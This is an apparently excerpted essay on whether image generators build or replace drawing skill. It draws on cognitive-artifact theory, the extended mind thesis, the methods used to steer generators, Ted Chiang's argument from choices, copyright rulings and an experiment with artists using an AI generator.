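David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, set out the idea behind retained gain in a 2016 Nautilus essay about cognitive artifacts, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as "any artificial device designed to aid some mental process". Krakauer noticed that people who become expert with an abacus can eventually put it away and move the beads in their heads. He calls such tools complementary. A mechanical calculator or a car's GPS also makes its user more effective, but a user who loses it is "no better than when we started". He calls these tools competitive.

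(Economists use "complement" in another sense, for a tool that raises demand for the workers who use it. A tool could be a complement in that sense and still teach its users nothing.)

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found Krakauer's definitions imprecise and tightened them. In his version, both complementary and competitive artifacts improve performance while someone is using them. Someone who has mastered a complementary artifact can then do the task at a similar level without it, using a mental equivalent. A competitive artifact leaves the person no better at the task without it, and possibly worse. H′ therefore rises to somewhere near HA with a complementary artifact, and stays at H or falls below it with a competitive one.

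One reason for the difference, according to Danaher, is that users can see an abacus's method as they watch a bead carry over from one column to the next, while a calculator hides its method. For execution skill, an image generator is like a calculator because it also hides its method. An abacus can teach arithmetic because people can use its method themselves, but nobody can draw by hand by removing noise, so seeing inside an image generator wouldn't help much either.

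The judgement is less clear for other parts of drawing. Someone who rejects thousands of pictures, as Silver did, might learn to see why a composition fails. That would be a retained gain in conceptual skill, but a test of line and proportion wouldn't detect it. A student can also generate a reference picture and copy it in pencil, as students have long copied prints. So whether a generator is complementary or competitive depends partly on how people use it, and finding out requires experiments that take it away again.

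Danaher thinks Krakauer's scheme should be a spectrum rather than two categories, and that it leaves out tools that nobody outgrows but that don't replace anyone's thinking. His example is a notepad and pen, which help him think better but don't do any of the thinking for him. An illustrator's sketchbook is a similar tool.

He then takes up a more general objection. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful, but almost nobody now wishes writing had never caught on. A tool that takes over one task changes which tasks are left. Someone with a to-do list no longer has to search their memory, but they have to write the list, keep it and remember to look at it. By the same reasoning, someone who uses an image generator gives up inking, takes on describing, comparing and correcting, and may be better off.

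Danaher accepts part of this, but he doesn't think one good precedent proves much. People moved on from memorising to other mental work that machines couldn't do, and he sees no guarantee that such work will always exist. He also draws on the philosopher Evan Selinger, who argues that some activities, such as telling someone you love them, are valuable because we are present and doing them ourselves. Crabapple says much the same about drawing.

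### New operations to think with

A tool can also make people more capable by giving them ideas they would not otherwise have had. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes two views of what computers are for: outsourcing, in which a person hands over a problem and gets back an answer, and cognitive transformation, in which the computer supplies new operations and the person starts to think in terms of them. For example, a practised Photoshop user can think of applying the clone stamp to a layer, which nobody could have thought of before the program existed.

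Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe any letter with 40 numbers, which it can turn back into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. To make a bolding tool, Carter and Nielsen averaged the 40 numbers over some bold fonts, did the same for some regular ones, and subtracted. Adding a little of that difference to any font makes it bolder:

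$$z_{\text{new}} = z + s\,(\bar z_{\text{bold}} - \bar z_{\text{regular}})$$

Here $z$ is the list of 40 numbers for the font, and $s$ sets how much bolder it gets. Users can build their own tools in the same way. If they drag five to ten fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) into one box and five to ten without serifs into another, they get a slider that adds or removes serifs.

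The network learned some typography. A crude program thickens a letter by adding pixels around its edges, which soon fills the hole in a capital A. The font tool lowers the bar of the A and thickens the inner strokes more slowly, so the hole stays open and the letter stays legible, as in many professional fonts. The tool was still a rough prototype and often left the tail off the Q.

Carter and Nielsen hope that people who use such tools will absorb these principles, but they report no experiment that tests this. A user might notice how the hole in the A changes, or might learn only that moving the slider to the right makes letters fatter. Carter and Nielsen admit that the principle stays implicit in the model and that an interface ought to bring it out. A fair test of retained gain would ask users to design a bold letter by hand before and after a month with the tool.

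A plain prompt box is much closer to outsourcing, because it offers few operations that a user could learn to think with. Carter and Nielsen were wary of software designed to be easy for novices, because an interface made only of familiar parts can't teach anyone much about its subject. By that standard, commercial products took a step backwards when they dropped controls over seed and guidance. The newer tools that accept a rough drawing do better. They resemble another system that Carter and Nielsen describe, from 2016, in which a user sketches the sole of a shoe and watches the rest of the shoe grow narrower and sleeker to fit. Someone who plays with that for an afternoon could well get a better sense of how a sole affects a shoe.

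### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to doubt that it is fair to test people by taking the tool away, natural as that seems. If they are right, what a person produces with the tool may simply be what that person can do.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a process outside the head counts as part of someone's thinking if we would have called it thinking had it happened inside the head. This is now known as the parity principle. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, but rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. An illustrator who scribbles a thumbnail sketch to see whether a composition works is doing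 something similar.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and goes there too. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Testing his memory without the notebook would be like testing hers after removing part of her brain.

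This fits drawing, since nobody tests an illustrator without a pencil, and so even H measures a person with a tool. Clark returns to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of our basic nature. A defender of generators can reasonably ask why a test of a person's ability should allow a pencil but not an image generator.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. An image generator does unevenly on them:

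1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant. Someone who generates every picture they make relies on the generator just as constantly, but someone who used it for a single project does not.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty. A generator on a phone is nearly always at hand, though its owner can change the model, refuse a prompt or close the service. An open model on the user's own computer is more dependable.
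3. He automatically accepts what he finds there. A careful user of a generator does the opposite and rejects most of what it makes.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason. A generated picture is new to its user, and the patterns behind it mostly come from other people's work.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary, so lacking it may not matter. The third feature, automatic acceptance, is a bigger problem. Users who accept pictures this way have the weakest claim to have made anything. As users become more discriminating, they treat the generator less like a memory and more like a person whose work they need to check.

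Those grounds are not enough to reject the whole idea, because the four features concern beliefs and drawing is a skill. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the original argument into a part about stored beliefs, like Otto's, and a part about processing, as with a calculator that someone always carries and uses. A generator is like the calculator in this respect, and the main requirement for processing is that the tool be reliably available, as many people's generators already are.

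But that requirement is too weak. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person, such as a spouse, secretary or collaborator, can play the notebook's part. If reliable access is enough for skills too, then a publisher with a dependable illustrator on staff can draw. Few people would accept that, and replacing the illustrator with a generator doesn't seem to change the answer. One possible reply comes from Clark, whom *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes as holding that the human organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" in extended thinking. Someone drawing with a pencil easily meets that condition, but when someone types a four-word prompt, the generator is more active than the person.

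Clark and Chalmers also grant that the abilities we carry everywhere are "of interest in [their] own right". So someone who accepts their whole argument about what counts as part of the mind can still ask what a person can draw with only a pencil. The answer matters in practice to a student choosing how to spend three years, or to an illustrator whose image generator has new terms of use.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think the older theory fails here because it assumed passive tools, such as a notebook, that make no suggestions. They compare a generator to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands, drawing on the whole history of pottery as well as the pot on the wheel. The person using it can then lose control without noticing. Their example is a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's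 swing. The game feels fluent and the racket feels like part of the arm, but some strokes are no longer quite the player's own.

They propose an intermediate category, "midtended" cognition, between what a person intends from within and what a tool adds from outside. Whether an activity fits the category depends partly on how small a step the person and the tool each take before the other responds. In their example, a designer pencils a few lines, an AI suggests how the drawing might continue, and she follows the suggestion or departs from it before drawing the next line. This is close to how she already works with her own half-formed sketches. They class exchanges of complete pieces as a form of conversation, so on their account a person who types a prompt and waits for the finished harbour scene is doing something closer to talking to an illustrator than to drawing.

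## How much of the picture does the person decide?

How much of the picture a person decides depends on how they steer the generator. There are seven common methods, which we can compare using the example of the old woman mending her net on the harbour wall.

### Steering with words

When a person uses only a prompt, they decide what the words specify and the model supplies the rest. Even the specified part is open to interpretation. In 2022 Danielle Baskin asked a generator for a "Bowl of soup in the style of Aubrey Beardsley", the Art Nouveau illustrator, and got what looked like a photograph of creamy soup with Beardsley's motifs in it. *Creative Amplifiers* (Zeller, 2023) calls this result, which nobody had decided on, a happy accident. Drawing skill is of little direct use when prompting, though someone who has studied drawing can ask by name for a three-quarter view or light from behind.

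The next method is to keep the prompt, change the seed many times and choose the best result. A user with forty harbour scenes decides which one to keep, but if the woman faces left in all forty, they can't choose one where she faces right. A trained eye helps a good deal, because the user has to notice when the wall and the boat are in different perspectives.

Conversational editing lets the user keep a picture and ask for a change to it, such as "turn her to face the sea and leave everything else alone". The model takes both the existing picture and the instruction as input. Decisions can now accumulate, since a user who is happy with the harbour can keep it and move on to the net. The model still determines how far the woman turns and where her shadow falls, and it may change things nobody mentioned. Someone who can draw will notice sooner that the far arm is too long, but has to correct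 it in words.

In The Conversation, the computer scientist who founded Playform AI, a platform for making art with AI, argues that words are the main obstacle. Visual artists mostly work from remembered images and other pictures, he writes, so a text box puts an extra barrier between them and the canvas. His company surveyed more than 500 artists and designers who had used systems such as DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their control over the result between 4 and 5. The survey covered early tools and came from a company with a rival product, so it is weak evidence about tools in 2026. His argument about language depends less on which tools artists use, because nobody could describe the exact curve of a boat's hull in words well enough for even a clever listener to reproduce it.

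### Steering with pictures

In image-to-image generation, the user supplies a prompt and a picture, which might be a two-minute sketch with a triangle for a woman and a slab for a wall. The program adds noise to the sketch instead of starting from pure noise, then cleans it up, guided by the prompt. A strength setting, also called denoise, controls how much noise the program adds. With fifty cleaning passes and a strength of 0.6, a typical program skips the first twenty passes and runs the last thirty. Skipping the early passes leaves the large shapes roughly where the user drew them. At 0.2 the user gets the sketch back, slightly tidied. At 1.0 the sketch has almost no effect. One programmer, writing on davidyat.es, describes the results as a sliding scale between the input picture and the model's interpretation of the prompt.

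This is the first method in which the person's drawing matters. They decide the layout, and a crude sketch is enough for that. But a single strength setting controls how much the generator changes the whole picture, and a setting high enough to turn a scribble into a finished watercolour is usually high enough to move the woman's hands. A lower setting keeps the hands closer to how the person drew them, including any mistakes.

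ControlNet, an add-on from 2023, gets round this by letting the user guide the picture with a line drawing, a stick figure in the right pose, or a map of which parts of the scene are near and far. Software can also extract any of these guides from a photograph. ControlNet is a second network, trained on pairs of guides and matching pictures while the original generator was left unchanged. At each cleaning pass, it adjusts the generator's internal signals so that the emerging picture follows the guide. The person decides the pose or the contours, and the model fills in colour, surface and light.

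ControlNet can generate an image that follows the lines of a user's drawing. An illustrator who can draw a foreshortened forearm will get one in ink, oils or whatever medium the prompt specifies. A beginner's forearm may come back beautifully lit but still badly drawn. The beginner can trace a photograph instead, though, so drawing skill helps but isn't required.

In inpainting, the user marks one region, such as the woman's left hand, and the program regenerates only that patch, blending it into its surroundings. In the davidyat.es essay, the programmer made a cat from a simple drawing at 75% strength, then drew a line where the foreleg should go and regenerated that part. Marking an area and rewriting the prompt also works, but the programmer finds that it tends to go better with some drawn guidance. Krita AI Diffusion, a plug-in for the open-source painting program Krita, combines these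 methods with ordinary brushes and layers. A person can paint the woman's face by hand, let the model fill in the wall, and paint over half of the wall if they dislike it.

After thirty or forty such repairs, the person has made a separate decision about most of what a viewer will look at, though the model supplied the texture of every patch it generated. Drawing skill helps throughout, both in spotting errors and in showing the software how to correct them.

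The last method changes the generator itself. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, an artist trains the model further on a set of their own drawings, often a few dozen. A network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to add to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. Let $B$ have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product is the same size as $W$, but the program has to learn only 16,000 numbers, which a good home computer can manage.

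The adapted model then produces harbours in a line similar to the artist's own. LoRA doesn't control where the woman sits, so people combine it with the other methods. It depends more on drawing skill than they do, because it needs a body of work to train on. However, someone other than the artist can train the model on those drawings.

### A rough count in bits

A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If each word of a 30-word prompt were a free choice from a vocabulary of 30,000, the prompt would contain about 15 bits a word ($\log_2 30{,}000 \approx 15$), or 450 bits in all. Real sentences are more predictable, so 10 bits a word, or 300 bits in all, is a more sensible guess.

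A full-colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 25 million bits to store. Much of that is redundant because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but a good compressed copy might still take 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits. The prompt contains about one five-thousandth as many bits as the compressed copy. The table gives equally rough estimates for other things a person might contribute.

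| Contribution | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 1 picture from 40 | All equally likely | 5 |
| Choosing 1 picture from 40,000 | All equally likely | 15 |
| A 30-word prompt | 10 bits a word | 300 |
| A sketch made of 200 points | Each placed to within a hundredth of the width and height | 2,700 |
| The finished picture | A 200-kilobyte file | 1,600,000 |

Choosing among generated pictures adds little information by this count. Claire Silver's choice of one picture from 40,000 amounts to about 15 bits, roughly the same as picking one word at random from a dictionary. The sketch adds as much information as nine prompts, all of it about position, which is hard to describe in words.

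The count has a serious flaw, though, because it treats every bit as equally important. Changing "old woman" to "small boy" takes very few bits and makes a different picture, while the grain of a wall that nobody looks at may take hundreds of thousands. A person drawing by hand doesn't make a million decisions either, since some of the detail comes from the roughness of the paper. The count does show that the model must supply most of the details in a prompted picture, but whether those details matter is a question about art.

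### Ted Chiang's argument from choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, offers the generalisation that art "results from making a lot of choices". By his estimate, a 10,000-word story takes something like 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt takes about 100, so the program has to make the rest. It can average the choices of earlier writers, which gives bland work, or imitate one particular writer, which gives derivative work. Chiang thinks the same is true of pictures, although a painter's choices are harder to count. In his view, someone who asks for a knight fighting a dragon may get an exquisite image but can't take credit for how exquisite it is.

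Chiang's best argument is against the obvious division of labour, in which the person makes the big choices and the machine makes the small ones. He thinks artistry lies in how the large and small choices affect each other, even in popular entertainment. He suggests that a thriller would probably stop being thrilling if every sentence were replaced with another that means the same. Novelists regularly meet people who treat writing the sentences as a chore and offer a great idea for a novel in return for half the proceeds. In the harbour scene, making the net too big for the woman is a large choice, but whether she looks defeated or merely busy could depend on the line of her neck. An illustrator may not know which she wants until she has drawn that line. If so, leaving the drawing to the machine also leaves it some of the decisions about what the picture should express.

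In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, Matteo Wong (2024) asks what ratio of decisions to canvas size would make something art. He argues that Chiang's standard would rank as lesser art a Dada collage of paper strips pasted down where they fell, and the lithographs Salvador Dalí made by firing ink-filled bullets at the stones. He says the same of Manet's and Monet's pictures, which the French art establishment ridiculed partly because they seemed to take less effort than academic painting.

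These examples refute the idea that more choices always make better art, but they are less effective against Chiang's complaint about how the program fills the gaps. Gravity arranged the paper strips, so their composition didn't come from other people's collages, whereas a generator fills the gaps in a prompt using patterns from pictures in which other artists made the choices.

Other replies accept Chiang's standard and claim that users of generators can meet it, for example through revision. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang calls the results very striking, and he grants that someone with sufficiently fine control over a generator would deserve to be called an artist. Keeping one picture in 5,000 amounts to only about 12 bits of information, so selection can't be the main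 reason to credit Miller. He also wrote detailed prompts and had the program revise its pictures repeatedly, so his later decisions could build on earlier ones.

Chiang doubts that many people will follow Miller, who has said he couldn't get comparable results from later releases. Chiang compares what Miller did to hacking Microsoft Paint into behaving like Photoshop. A company that wants a wide audience has little reason to sell a tool that takes months to produce a picture.

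Defenders who accept the standard can also point to photography. Chiang suspects that early cameras seemed to offer few choices too, and that people discovered many more over time. He doesn't expect the same of text prompts, because a painter makes far more decisions than a few hundred words can convey. In a later interview, published in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), he said an artist's tool must offer many degrees of freedom, as Photoshop does, and the artist must be able to predict the effect of each operation. He said existing generative AI programs did neither.

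That describes a prompt box well, but not Krita with the plug-in. Someone who draws the guide lines can put any contour anywhere and predict fairly well where it will end up. The programmer at davidyat.es agrees that people who keep the first result have in effect commissioned a picture, but calls such pictures the "ground floor" of what the technology can do. Chiang could answer that the more a person draws, the less the generator contributes, so the credit goes to the drawing. His argument therefore holds against one way of using these systems, the way most people use them.

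### How copyright law has judged it

Courts and copyright offices have to answer this question because people apply to register pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025), published after more than 10,000 public comments, concludes that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, at least with the technology of the time.

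In a small demonstration, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also asked for "highly detailed wood" and included technical terms about lighting and focus. The image showed the cat and the pipe but not the wood, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The prompt also left the cat's breed, colouring and pose to the system. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

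The legal reasoning comes from older disputes between people. In one, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeals court held that these didn't make the organisation a joint author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a set of maps, and he counted as the author because the printer had only transcribed what he specified. The Copyright Office compares people who write prompts to the organisation, since their instructions convey ideas and the system determines how those ideas look.

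The Office held that revising a prompt doesn't make the user an author, because the user is only "re-rolling" the dice. A publishers' association had compared such users to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it matches the picture in mind. The Authors Guild compared them to gamblers at a roulette wheel, and the Office sided with the Guild. The Office also held that selecting an image doesn't make someone its author. The law professor Daniel Gervais had given it the example of someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery, which doesn't make that person the author. Jackson Pollock, by contrast, chose the colours, layers and texture of his paintings and moved his own body to apply the paint.

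The dice comparison works for a system that starts afresh with every request, but much less well for conversational editing, which keeps most of the picture from one request to the next. The Office said that better control might call for a different conclusion.

Jason Allen's case shows how much depends on the point. His *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024), the Office refused to register it later that year. Suppose each of the 624 prompts gave him four pictures. If every round started from nothing, he chose one picture out of 2,496, which is about 11 bits. If he picked one of the four each time and built the next round on it, his choices come to nearly 1,250 bits, before counting any of the words. (These figures are illustrative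 and don't reconstruct what he did.)

Allen also edited the picture in Photoshop. Mondaq recounts that the Copyright Office's review board accepted that his own edits were original enough to protect. It would not protect the parts generated by Midjourney or Gigapixel AI, and Allen would not exclude them from his claim. He sued in September 2024. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his August 2025 motion, in which he argues that nobody could call the picture ordinary, since it "literally won a state art competition". The prize is evidence that the picture was good, but it doesn't show how much of it was Allen's work. In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) described him as selecting his favourite from an array of machine-made images and modestly revising it.

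The refusal still stood and the case was still pending in federal court in Colorado when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) came out on 28 May. The Supreme Court had already declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned a picture whose owner said a machine had made it by itself. That appears to settle that an AI can't be the author in the United States, but not how much a person must do to become one.

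Inpainting, in which a person selects regions of an image for the AI to regenerate, has fared better under copyright. On 30 January 2025, the day after releasing its report on AI and copyright, the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by Kent Keirsey, the head of the image software company Invoke. Keirsey had started from a generated picture and inpainted regions of it about 35 times. The Office first refused the application, then approved it after seeing a time-lapse recording of the work. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated pieces, as it would for a collage, but not the pieces themselves. A court could still disagree with the registration, since it is an administrative decision.

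The Office had already protected a drawing that someone fed into a generator. For *Rose Enigma*, Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with rosebuds by hand and had an AI system render it realistically. The Office registered the outline and the positions of the leaves because they remained visible in the output, and excluded the realistic lips and lighting. But it refused a picture that an applicant had made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph, because the photograph was no longer clear enough in the result.

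These distinctions aren't always convincing. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the Office treats some tools as merely assistive, including those that remove an unwanted object from a picture. Such a tool has to invent whatever was behind the object. The Office doesn't explain why the user has more control over that invention than over the output of a prompt.

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion about prompting. A man named Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger used it without permission. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing the results, reflected his own aesthetic judgement. It treated him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. The court agreed with the Americans that copyright requires a human author and differed only over whether work like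 Li's is enough. Its judgment stands but doesn't bind other Chinese courts. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated images of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer couldn't show enough original input.

### Authorship without skill

None of these rulings can settle who has the skill, because copyright law doesn't require skill. The US Supreme Court has described the required level of creativity as "extremely low" and has held that hard work alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright. A toddler's scribble can qualify, while a perfect hand-painted copy of a Rembrandt can't, even though very few people alive could make one. In 1951 an appeals court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result and copyright it.

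Authorship also varies from country to country, even when a person's ability stays the same. Li would have drawn equally well in Washington and Beijing, but the US Copyright Office would probably have turned him down if he had applied with the same picture.

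## Does a generator improve the work of people who can already draw?

Li won his case in Beijing because of the choices he had made, and the court didn't need to decide whether he would have made a better picture by hand. To answer that question, researchers have to watch the same people work with and without a generator. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) did this with 219 Chinese-speaking artists in August and September 2024.

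Most of the participants were art students or near the start of their careers, although the paper calls them professional illustrators. Their average age was about 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full time in art or design. All of them could draw, and about four in five had tried an AI image tool before.

Each artist illustrated two passages on the same day, with up to 150 minutes for each. The passages were picked at random from twelve taken from well-known novels. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, the researchers chose 168 artists at random, offered them a generator called Tiamat, and gave them half an hour to learn it. Tiamat is comparable to Midjourney but built for Chinese prompts. The other 51 artists worked without AI again. Everyone earned 100 yuan (about $14) for taking part, and the best picture in each round won 10,000 yuan.

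The 51 were there because people may tire or warm up between a first and a second picture. Subtracting their change from the change in the other group removes that effect:

$$\text{effect of access} = (\bar q_2 - \bar q_1)_{\text{offered the tool}} - (\bar q_2 - \bar q_1)_{\text{not offered it}}$$

Here $\bar q_1$ and $\bar q_2$ are a group's average scores on the first and second pictures. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

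The artists recorded their screens or desks as they worked, and the researchers took a still from each recording every 15 minutes. Twelve judges, all professors or professionals with at least five years' experience, scored the stills and the finished pictures from 0 to 100. They didn't know who had made a picture or whether AI was involved, and no judge saw two stages of the same picture, so no judge could reward a picture for improving. Recordings from 146 of the 219 artists were usable.

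### The quality curve

Chen and colleagues plot an artist's scores against time and call the result a quality curve. Its height shows how good the picture is at a given moment, and its slope shows how much another 15 minutes improves the picture.

Artists averaged 53 points after 15 minutes with the generator, a score that had taken them 60 minutes by hand. Their progress with the generator then slowed sharply, and by 60 minutes, another 15 minutes made no detectable difference. The hand-drawn pictures kept improving until about 120 minutes. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, the two kinds of picture no longer differed significantly in quality.

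Chen and colleagues think this happens because the generator supplies detail at once. A hand-drawn picture gets better over the hours the artist spends adding detail. With a generated picture, the artist can only adjust it or try other ideas, and neither is sure to improve it.

An artist who watches her progress has a simple way to decide when to stop. If $q(t)$ is the quality after $t$ minutes, and $c$ is the smallest improvement she considers worth another quarter of an hour, she stops when

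$$q(t) - q(t-15) < c$$

The following scores are invented, apart from the two 53s, and $c$ is 2 points.

| Minutes | By hand | With the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 53 |
| 30 | 34 | 60 |
| 45 | 45 | 64 |
| 60 | 53 | 65 (she stops) |
| 90 | 59 | 67 |
| 120 | 65 | 69 |
| 150 | 71 | 71 |

When she draws by hand, she is still gaining 3 points every 15 minutes at the deadline, so she works until the end and scores 71. With the generator, she gains only 1 point between 45 and 60 minutes, so she stops after an hour with a score of 65. That is much better than she could have drawn by hand in an hour, but 6 points lower than she would have scored by working without the tool until the deadline.

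The real artists behaved somewhat like this. Access to the generator cut the time they spent by 24 minutes on average. Most of them worked until the time limit when working by hand, but with the generator a second group stopped at around 60 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that an artist was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had brought 10 points less improvement, with or without the generator. They conclude that artists applied the same rule both times and that only the curve had changed. On that account, "worse motivation" in the paper's title means that effort brought a smaller reward, not that the artists cared less.

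One figure from the same estimates fits this account less well. After 15 minutes without improvement, artists who were offered the tool had about a 10% chance of stopping on their first picture and a 17% chance on their second. In the control group, the chance went from 11% to 12%. So on the second picture, artists with the generator seem to have been more willing to stop even when they were progressing at the same rate, although the difference is close to what random variation could produce. Perhaps a picture that already looks finished is easier to leave, or adjusting a generated picture is less fun than drawing one, as Crabapple would expect.

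### Were the pictures better?

On average, access to the generator raised final scores by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores). The p-value was 0.25, so if access had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a slight loss (about −0.1) to a moderate gain (about 0.4). A fifth of the artists offered the tool didn't use it, but these figures include their scores. If the offer didn't affect those scores, the average gain among artists who used the tool would be about 0.19.

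In the paper, 36% of the artists did worse with AI than without it. That is fewer than chance alone would give. If the generator had made no difference to anyone, about half the artists would still have scored lower on their second picture, because some passages are harder to illustrate and judges disagree. So we can't tell from this figure which artists the tool harmed, though Chen and colleagues say that for the 36% the loss of motivation outweighed the benefit of the tool.

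Chen and colleagues argue that the 36% of artists who did worse on the second picture traded quality for time, because 83% of them (30% of all the artists) also spent less time on it. But 77% of all the artists spent less time, including 73% of those whose work improved, so cutting time was only a little more common among those who did worse. The pattern differed significantly from the control group's, so access to the generator changed something, but it is weak evidence that any particular artist lost quality by stopping early.

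In HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), Jie Gong, one of the researchers, says the technology "encourages people to settle for 'good enough'" and won't help anyone get the best output. The stopping times fit her first claim. The second is harder to reconcile with her data, since the generator reduced the share of low-scoring pictures and increased the share of high-scoring ones. Although some people stopped at good enough, others evidently used the tool to make something very good.

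The time limit may have favored the generator. Most artists working by hand were still drawing when the 150 minutes ran out, and a book illustrator can spend days on a picture. The hand-drawn curve had caught up with the generator's by the deadline, and nobody knows whether it would have risen above it with more time. But Tiamat in the summer of 2024 was much weaker than the generators of late 2026, and the curve for a newer model might start higher, flatten later, or both.

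This experiment captures only one of the four measures of capability: assisted gain, the difference between what people make with the tool and what they make without it. The researchers didn't paste the passages into Tiamat and have the judges score the results, so we don't know what the artists added to the machine's own work. The 53 points at 15 minutes are the nearest substitute, but by then the artists had already written prompts and rejected pictures. The artists also didn't draw a third picture by hand afterwards to show whether their unassisted drawing had changed. Assisted gain also ignores time. An artist who makes an equally good picture 24 minutes sooner has an assisted gain of zero, but she is better off if she is paid by the picture.

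A single quality score can hide a gain in one quality and a loss in another. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, asked 36 people, mostly not professional designers, to make social media adverts for a research group, once with a generator and once without. Five members of the group and 155 online volunteers then rated the adverts without knowing which had been made with AI. Both sets of judges found the AI-supported adverts more creative and less conventional, but no more useful. The group's members also thought these adverts suited its brand no better, and criticised some as too busy. Chen and colleagues' judges marked originality, logic, technical skill and emotional expression separately, but the paper's results are for overall quality, so they could hide a similar trade-off.

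### Why drawing scores stopped predicting results

The result most relevant to skill is that artists' scores on the first picture predicted their scores on the second less well among those who used the generator. In the control group, the correlation between the two scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean that the first score predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it predicted nothing. Among artists who used the generator, the correlation was only 0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. The first score therefore accounted for 18% of the variation in second scores in the control group and less than 2% among the generator's users (these shares are the squares of the correlations).

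Chen and colleagues' explanation is that execution skill matters less when the machine does the execution. Artists differ a great deal in how well they handle line and perspective, and those differences show in pictures they draw by hand but not in pictures a generator renders. The remaining differences between pictures come from the ideas, so Chen and colleagues think creative skills become more important. They also found that the weakest quarter of the artists gained most, but the differences between quarters weren't statistically significant, and the control group of 51 had only about 13 people in each quarter.

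The fall in correlation from 0.43 to 0.13 may be smaller than it looks. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in twenty in groups of this size, according to a standard test. The lower figure also comes only from artists who chose to use the generator, while the control group includes people who would have chosen not to use it.

If the fall is real, at least two other things could explain it. Results with a generator may depend on a different skill, such as describing a picture well or spotting the best of twenty versions, which some people who draw well have and others lack. Or they may depend on luck, because one artist gets a superb picture on the third random seed and an equally able artist never gets one.

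We can use a little arithmetic to work out how to tell these explanations apart. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable drawing ability and everything that varies from one picture to the next, such as the passage, the judges and the artist's mood. The control group's 0.43 then means that stable ability accounts for 43% of the variance in scores. Each row below describes a case that would produce the observed correlation of 0.13 between the scores of an artist's hand-drawn and assisted pictures.

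| With the generator | Spread of scores | Correlation between two assisted pictures by the same artist |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing ability matters less and nothing replaces it | About a quarter narrower | 0.04 |
| Another stable talent replaces most of it | Unchanged | 0.43 |
| Luck replaces most of it | Unchanged | 0.04 |

The last column would be the most informative, but it can't be filled in from this experiment because each artist made only one picture with the tool. A second assisted picture from each artist would have shown whether the winners were good at using a generator or just got lucky.

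There is evidence from outside art that working well with AI is a separate talent. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chatbots. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and with AI separately, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. The correlation between the two abilities was at most 0.64, and at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI couldn't be predicted from the ability to work alone. People who were better at working out what the chatbot knew got more from it, but were no better at answering by themselves.

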